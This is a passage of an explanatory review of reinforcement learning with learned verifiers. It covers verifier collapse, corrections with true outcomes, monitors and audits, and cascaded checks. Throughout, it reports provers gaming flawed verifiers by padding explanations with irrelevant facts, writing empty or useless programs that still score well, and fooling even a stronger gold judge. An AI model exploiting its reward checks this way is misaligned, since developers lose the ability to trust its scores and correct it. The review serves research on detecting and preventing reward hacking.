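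The best version reached 77.0% on IFEval after 100 steps. The original collapse happened over 400 steps, so this doesn't show that the fixes would hold for that long. A separate, stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-20B, raised the score to 82.4% in 200 steps without any of these fixes. A frozen copy of the original model, used as a separate verifier for the same number of steps, didn't improve the score.

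A verifier can also start to reject almost everything. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained models without an answer key, treating the most common answer as correct. In one comparison, they combined this with an existing method that trains a model to check and revise its own answers. The verifier came to reject nearly every solution, right or wrong. The model then revised answers that had been correct, and its final accuracy fell from about 45% to almost zero.

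Pan and colleagues blame the training data. Solutions that reach the most common answer tend to look alike, while wrong solutions vary widely, so the verifier overlearned the features of the wrong ones. They avoided the collapse in their own system by training on equal numbers of both kinds and using a different reinforcement learning algorithm. Because they made both changes at once, the comparison doesn't show how much each helped. Unlike the drift towards leniency, this failure doesn't obviously depend on shared weights, so unbalanced data could also cause it in a separate verifier.

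With these changes, a verifier with 1.7 billion parameters went from rejecting about 22% of incorrect solutions to rejecting nearly 50%. It wrongly rejected only about 5% of correct ones. The verifier also needed room to reason before giving a verdict. Without that room, its judgements shrank within 100 training steps to bare statements that an answer was correct or wrong, and became less accurate.

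Singh and colleagues describe two further collapses. Their verifier scores two programs at a time, and they convert each score to a scale from 0 to 1. The correct score is 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. When the reward was 1 minus the distance between the verifier's score and the correct score, the verifier learned to score every program near 0.5.

A verifier that can't tell good programs from bad ones loses nothing by scoring every program 0.5. If half of the programs are correct, a score of 0.5 always receives a reward of 0.5, while a confident guess receives 1 half the time and 0 the other half, for the same average. Singh and colleagues therefore rewarded only scores within 0.2 of the truth. A score of 0.5 then gets nothing, while confident guesses still average 0.5, so the verifier has an incentive to commit to a guess and learn which one is right. The drawback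 is that a score that accurately reflects doubt no longer gets any reward.

The other collapse affected the prover. When both programs in a pair were wrong, the shared model could earn the full verification reward by scoring both near zero. Empty programs were the easiest to score this way, so the prover drifted towards writing empty or obviously wrong ones. Singh and colleagues fixed this by training the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program. With both fixes, the model solved 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points more problems on a single attempt than one trained only to write programs.

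A separate prover wouldn't receive the verifier's reward, so training wouldn't reward it for writing empty programs. The collapse therefore results from combining the roles, and doesn't show that adversarial rounds in general fail this way.

### Correcting the verifier with true outcomes

The most direct way to stop an exploit is to find out which highly scored answers are wrong and retrain the verifier on the results. In the toy experiment from *Proof-Carrying Cognition* described earlier, retraining raised the true reward that a search procedure reached, though it remained far below the level reached with a sound verifier. With a frozen verifier, the search settled within about 15 steps on programs that the verifier overrated, and it stayed there. The corrections required running 250 programs per search, in batches of 25.

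A larger version of the experiment tested whether such corrections only patch known exploits. It had about 10 billion possible programs and three search procedures. One procedure detected each correction and then moved to programs unlike those the experimenters had just checked. The frozen verifier overrated this search's final programs by 0.264 on average, and the corrected verifier by 0.039. True reward was also higher with the corrections, at 0.279 compared with 0.206.

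The corrections therefore improved the verifier's judgement of programs nobody had checked. But with a sound verifier, the three searches reached between 0.59 and 0.68. In one of the other searches, correction did not raise true reward until the experimenters fixed a flaw that made the search use outdated scores.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* also reports an experiment with real reinforcement learning, in which the prover, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 400 steps to write short Python programs. The verifier was a simple statistical model that used a program's text and structure to predict how well it would do on its tests. In two of the four conditions, the experimenters refitted the verifier every 25 steps on 10% of the prover's recent programs, with labels that came either from running the programs or from a language model's estimates.

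| Source of the reward | Verifier's score at the end | True reward at the end | Highest true reward during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen verifier | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Verifier refitted on a language model's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Verifier refitted on true outcomes | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Running every program | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

With the frozen verifier, the prover ended up writing very short, useless programs that still scored well. Refitting the verifier prevented most of this damage, and it worked better with true outcomes than with the language model's labels, which were off by 0.32 on average. Labelling errors could also hurt systems such as DeepSeekMath-V2, which replaced human labels with a model's own in its last rounds, although its labelling procedure was much more careful.

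Even with true outcomes, the verifier overrated the final programs by 0.13, and true reward ended well below its peak. The overrating probably doesn't explain all of that decline, because true reward also fell when the experimenters ran every program. The experiment used a very crude verifier and only one run per condition, so the exact differences may not hold in other experiments.

Choosing which answers to check is also difficult. In the toy setting, 150 labels on programs the verifier had favoured improved it more than 1,500 labels on random programs. On real Python code, labelling favoured programs worked no better than labelling random ones. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* suggests, without testing this, that correcting the verifier on the programs it favours may make it worse at ranking the rest. If so, this would resemble the refresh trap.

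How the verifier learns from its mistakes also matters. When the experimenters showed a language-model judge a list of its past errors, its scores became less accurate. When they instead trained a small model to adjust the judge's scores based on features of the code, the error fell by 59%. Adjusting all the scores uniformly could not have stopped an exploit, because the same program would still have ranked first.

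### Surviving the attackers tried so far

A verifier that withstands a known set of attackers for a fixed number of steps may still be unsound, because these tests cover only the solutions those few attackers found. An attack that fails after 8,000 steps might succeed after 20,000, or with a different reward or starting model.

The number of attackers also limits what a test can show. Suppose one in five methods of training an attacker would produce one that defeats a verifier. If a developer picks three methods at random, all three attackers will fail about half the time, and the verifier will look robust.

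Kirchner and colleagues describe their own attacks as "far from complete". They did not try some standard methods, including attacks that use the verifier's weights to search for inputs it will wrongly accept. Zhang and colleagues note that their test of Claude Haiku 4.5 covered only two deceptive strategies, so it can't establish the limit on false acceptances that their guarantees need.

The number of steps an attacker needs is still a useful estimate of how hard the verifier is to fool. Rounds of checkability training clearly made the verifier harder to fool on grade-school mathematics. Whether they made it hard enough depends on how long the developer's own prover will train against the verifier and how capable that prover is when it starts.

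## Whether a failing verifier can be noticed in time

A developer who notices that a verifier is failing can stop training, return to an earlier version of the prover, and repair or replace the verifier. But the developer can't detect the failure from the verifier's own score, because exploits raise it. In all four rubric runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, that score peaked at or just before the end of training, but in the two runs with the weak verifier, the panel's score had peaked around midway through training.

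### What a training record can reveal

Developers can also record every problem, answer and verdict, along with the prover's internal probabilities. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, asked whether such a record could expose wrong answers that the verifier accepts. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward.)

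Two customers might order software in identical words but want slightly different things, and the tests might not cover the difference. The prover then gets the same requests and test results for both, so it writes the same programs and goes through the same training. All 900 accepted programs might suit the first customer while 300 of them fail the second. The records of requests, programs and test results are identical, so a monitor that reads only those records will either raise a false alarm for the first customer or miss the failures for the second.

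Moya and colleagues use this kind of argument to prove three limits. No monitor that sees only the record is guaranteed to detect accepted errors. Even a developer who knows that some exist can't be sure which answers are wrong. No adjustment to training is guaranteed to make the errors rarer without also making correct answers rarer, because an update that removes one customer's bad programs may remove the other's good ones.

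A monitor can still work on a particular task, especially if the developer knows what a good answer looks like. Anyone who read the agent's final answers in *Gaia2* could see that strings of code didn't answer the question. It would be harder to notice that a solution to a probability problem had overlooked one case.

Developers need ground-truth labels both to discover that a verifier accepts wrong answers and to retrain it to reject them, but discovery takes far fewer labels. If 2% of accepted answers are wrong, labeling 149 randomly chosen accepted answers gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Collecting 1,000 such errors for retraining would take about 50,000 labels.

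The timing of the check matters too. Moya and colleagues simulated simple provers that started with different shares of errors among their accepted answers. At 10%, correctness rose along with the reward, and at 50%, correctness fell from the start. At 30%, correctness rose for a while and then fell, so an early check would have missed the decline.

### Harder problems without labels

Labels are scarcest on the problems where a developer most needs a verifier. Kirchner and colleagues left open whether a verifier trained on problems with known answers would work on problems without them, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

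A verifier's scores can change meaning as problems get harder. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) had one language model score another's solutions to competition problems from 0 to 1. On easier problems, correct solutions averaged 0.90 and incorrect ones 0.33. On the hardest, the averages were 0.64 and 0.26. A developer who set the acceptance threshold using easy problems would probably reject many correct solutions to hard ones.

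A verifier's training may carry over only partly to other kinds of proofs. Nie and colleagues trained their verifier on competition proofs, and the training helped much less on research-level ones.

Another option is to treat the prover's own most common answer as the label. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 37% of such labels were right at the start of one study, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. When a label was wrong, most of the prover's other wrong answers didn't match it, so they correctly received no reward. But this method is less reliable on harder problems. In another study, the most common answer was wrong on 26% of problems in one mathematics benchmark and 73% in a harder one.

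Training on these labels can also fail without any visible sign. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the score kept rising. In another study, true labels for 20% of problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

### An experiment with an exact true score

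Most experiments on reward hacking measure true quality with other models or incomplete tests, which can themselves be wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a task where a program can calculate the true score of every answer.

The task is to explain decisions about access to software tools. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and whether the message contains personal data, and a list of rules determines whether to allow or block it. Because there are only 124,416 possible requests, a program can check them all. For any decision, it can find the smallest sets of facts that guarantee the outcome, whatever the other features are.

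The prover, a model with 4 billion parameters, explains each decision in a few sentences. Apart from small penalties for length and for stating the wrong decision, its true score is

2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the facts it cites that matter, and R is the share of the necessary facts that it cites.

Arunkumar and colleagues built seven flawed verifiers and used each one to train the prover for 150 steps. One gave full marks if the cited facts were enough to guarantee the decision, even if the explanation also cited irrelevant facts. An explanation from late in training with this verifier cited eight facts, only three of which mattered. P was 3/8 and R was 1, for a true score of 0.55, but the verifier gave it 1.00.

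On 96 cases with rules that the prover hadn't trained on, this verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to an average of 0.871. The prover's explanations weren't unusual in word count, so a check on length would have missed the padding.

### Auditing a verifier before training

Arunkumar and colleagues also tried to predict which verifiers would cause trouble. In an audit that doesn't need a prover, they wrote explanations of known quality, including faithful, incomplete, padded and irrelevant ones, and had each verifier score them.

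The audit measures how often the verifier gives the worse of two texts the higher score, counting a tie as half a mistake. It also measures whether the verifier's scores are too high or too low on average. The table compares these results with the prover's true score after training and gives two figures where the researchers did two runs.

| Verifier | Prefers the worse text | Average error | True score after training |
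|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the exact score | 0% | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only that the cited facts are enough | 20.9% | Too high | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only that no necessary fact is missing | 19.3% | Too high | 0.692 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 45.3% | Too high | 0.714 |
| Misreads 5% of facts as cited or not cited | 8.0% | Too low | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of facts | 19.2% | Too low | 0.678, 0.648 |
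| Misreads 30% of facts | 35.1% | Too low | 0.641 |
| Confuses similar facts | 3.6% | Too high | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses rules with one missing | 6.6% | Too low | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Uses a language model to identify the cited facts | 9.0% | Too low | 0.865 |

The prover learned to pad its explanations when trained with either of the two verifiers that ignored irrelevant facts. The verifier that checked only the decision soon gave every answer in a batch the same score, so the prover learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. Random misreadings weakened the training signal. The last three verifiers did little or no harm because they usually ranked explanations correctly, even when their scores were wrong.

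In these runs, the loss of true score compared with exact training was roughly

β × s × u,

where s is how often the verifier prefers the worse text, and u is the share of training steps in which the scores in a batch differ. The researchers estimated β as 1.81 for verifiers that score too high and 0.77 for those that score too low. For the first run with the verifier that accepted any sufficient set of facts, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or 0.21, and the actual loss was 0.20. But they fitted the formula to these same runs, so the match isn't a successful prediction.

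The language-model judge was a better test of the audit. At the start of training, it scored the prover's explanations at 0.884, above their true score of 0.731, so the researchers informally expected the prover to exploit it. The audit suggested the prover would not, because the judge usually ranked texts correctly and on average scored them slightly too low. Training the prover against the judge did no measurable harm, but the researchers tried this only once.

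They then recorded their predictions and repeated the experiment with different software and a second model. The verifier that accepted any sufficient set of facts reduced the true score in all ten repeat runs, and in seven of them the loss was more than twice its standard error. As before, verifiers that gave overly high scores did more damage than others with the same rate of ranking mistakes.

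The size of the damage did not replicate. The repeat runs lost 0.017 to 0.096, versus an average of 0.218 in the original experiment. For the first repeat, the formula predicted a loss of 0.311, but the actual loss was 0.084. Neither the number of trainable parameters nor the numerical precision explained the difference. An audit like this may therefore identify the more dangerous verifiers without predicting how much harm they will do.

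The repeat runs also provide a little evidence about more capable provers. The second model, Phi-3.5-mini, lost 0.017 at first, but it lost 0.087 after longer initial training had made it better at the task. But longer initial training didn't make the original model lose more, and the researchers trained no model larger than 4 billion parameters.

Developers can miss an exploit if they look only at the total score, even when that score is exact. When the researchers tested six versions of the model on real access policies, the one that had learned to pad with irrelevant facts had the highest average score, 0.779, although the differences between versions could be chance. It also cited nearly every relevant fact, which made up for the irrelevant ones.

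For most tasks, the weak point of an audit is the set of test texts. Deleting one important rule from the verifier's list made it misjudge 10.1% of all possible requests, but only someone with the full list could discover this. If a prover's mistakes are too subtle for the people or models who write the test texts to notice, the texts won't include such mistakes, and a verifier that misses them can still pass.

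### A warning from the prover's own probabilities

Running a panel of frontier models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a measure that uses only the prover and the rubric, which they call the self-internalization gap. They calculate it as follows:

1. The current prover sees a question together with its rubric and writes ten answers.
2. For each answer, the researchers calculate the average log-probability per token that the prover assigns to it, once with the rubric in the prompt and once without.
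3. They subtract the first figure from the second and average the result over 300 questions.

Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.8 with the rubric and −1.1 without it. The gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 1.35 times as likely when the prover can see the rubric. As the prover learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing it, the gap moves towards zero. If training instead starts to reward the verifier's mistakes, the gap may stop closing or widen again.

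In all four main runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97). It also peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's score, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. With the weak medical verifier, it also worked for larger provers. Stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% in panel score for provers of three sizes, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the verifier's peak.

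The gap could also close if the answers the prover wrote with the rubric became worse. The panel checked these answers in the runs with the weak verifier and found that they stayed good. Longer answers don't explain the results either, because answers lengthened most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

This success is consistent with the limits that Moya and colleagues proved. A developer can calculate the gap without knowing which answers are correct, so it isn't guaranteed to work. It worked here partly because the prover could already use the rubric well. In medicine, the untrained prover scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the rubric, which is higher than training ever achieved without it. A rubric that requires a valid proof doesn't show how to find one, so the gap may be much less useful in mathematics.

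The measure also can't reveal faults in the rubric. With the strong medical verifier, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric mostly preferred the original model's answers. The correlations show agreement with the panel, whose members matched human experts well but far from perfectly, scoring 79 to 81 out of 100. If the prover and the panel misunderstand the same medical fact, neither measure will reveal the mistake.

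### Correcting the prover with a sample of labels

Developers who can label some of the accepted answers don't have to wait for a warning. Moya and colleagues use such labels, which they call audits, to correct the prover during training. Their method changes each update to

g − λPh.

Here g is the usual update, which makes accepted answers more common, and h is the direction that would make the known errors more common. P removes the part of h that would change how fast acceptance rises, and λ sets the strength of the correction. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, any probability the correction takes from accepted errors must go to correct answers.

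They tested the method on a model with 0.5 billion parameters that had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each problem included a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones were wrong, so the model could pass by copying the hint.

| Training method | Correct answers on new problems |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.2% |
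| Correction, with labels for all accepted answers | 97.2% |
| Correction, with labels for a quarter of accepted answers | 95.2% |

With ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, so its score looked almost perfect. The correction worked without any change to the verifier, but it was tested against only one exploit, which was obvious and worked on every problem. A sample of labels will be less informative when errors take many forms, and labelling a quarter of the mathematical proofs accepted from a prover would be very expensive.

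The theory assumes that the labels are correct, that they cover every accepted error the prover produces, and that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. If the labeller can't recognise some errors, the correction could backfire. Recognised errors would become rarer while acceptance kept rising, and unrecognised errors could make up some of the difference.

### Passing doubtful answers to a stronger verifier

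Kiyani and colleagues save resources by using a weak verifier for clear cases and a stronger one for the rest. The weak verifier gives each answer a score w between 0 and 1. The system accepts answers with high scores, rejects those with low scores, and sends the others to the stronger verifier.

A rule that accepts answers with high scores, rejects those with low scores and sends the rest to a strong check is provably optimal if the cheap verifier is calibrated, meaning that answers it scores 0.8, for example, are correct 80% of the time. Suppose a strong check costs $1, accepting a wrong answer costs $20 and rejecting a correct one costs $5. Without a strong check, accepting an answer with score w costs 20(1 − w) dollars on average, and rejecting it costs 5w dollars. The cheapest policy is therefore to accept scores above 0.95, reject those below 0.2 and send the rest to the strong check.

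Training a prover against the small verifier can destroy this calibration. If the prover learns to write answers that score 0.99 but are right only half the time, accepting one costs $10 on average instead of 20 cents. These answers never reach the stronger verifier, because the rule sends it only answers with middling scores.

A second version of the method doesn't assume calibration. It also sends a random sample of the high- and low-scoring answers to the stronger verifier, and it raises the score needed for acceptance when that verifier finds errors among the high-scoring ones. The guarantee covers any sequence of answers, so in principle it applies to a prover that changes during training.

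However, the guarantee takes effect slowly. Suppose the method checks a tenth of the high- and low-scoring answers and adjusts its thresholds with a step size of 0.05, and the guarantee must hold with 95% confidence. After 1,000 incorrect answers, the share accepted without a strong check could still exceed the target by 35 percentage points. After 100,000, it could exceed the target by about 3 points. In the experiments, error rates settled close to their targets, but the researchers didn't train the prover to exploit the weak verifier.

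The method solved 43.1% of small sudoku puzzles with an average of 2.87 strong checks per puzzle. Checking every move solved 44.2% but took 5.32 checks, while the weaker verifier alone solved 33.6%. The method saved fewer checks on the hardest mathematics problems, where the weaker verifier's scores were less decisive. It solved 60% of those problems with two strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 checks when the stronger verifier judged every answer.

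In both experiments, the stronger verifier had the correct answers. If it were a more capable model without those answers, the guarantee would limit only how often the method accepts answers that this model would reject. A wrong answer that both verifiers accepted would count as correct, so it wouldn't tighten the threshold for acceptance.

### Errors that fool the reference too

Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers trained provers against judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, and used a separate, stronger "gold" judge to measure true quality. The provers learned to write answers that fooled the gold judge as well, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. A developer who relied on the gold judge would have mistaken the exploit for a large improvement.

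Models that look specifically for reward hacking also have trouble with subtle cases. In one study in the survey, comparing ten records of coding agents at a time raised a model's score for finding planted exploits from 0.45 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect. But scores stayed between 0 and 0.4 for exploits that depended on what the code meant.

Developers can also keep testing a prover on easier problems with known answers while it trains on harder ones. This would expose an exploit that works on both, such as an opening phrase that always gets a proof accepted, but it could miss a false step that appears only in advanced proofs. The automatic labels in DeepSeekMath-V2 could also miss such a step, because the verifier being trained helped produce them.

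Some errors eventually become visible without a judge. A program with a bug may crash when someone uses it, and an engineer can then trace the fault. But a false step in a written proof may stay hidden until someone formalises the argument or finds a counterexample, and by then the prover may have learned to repeat the mistake in many other proofs.
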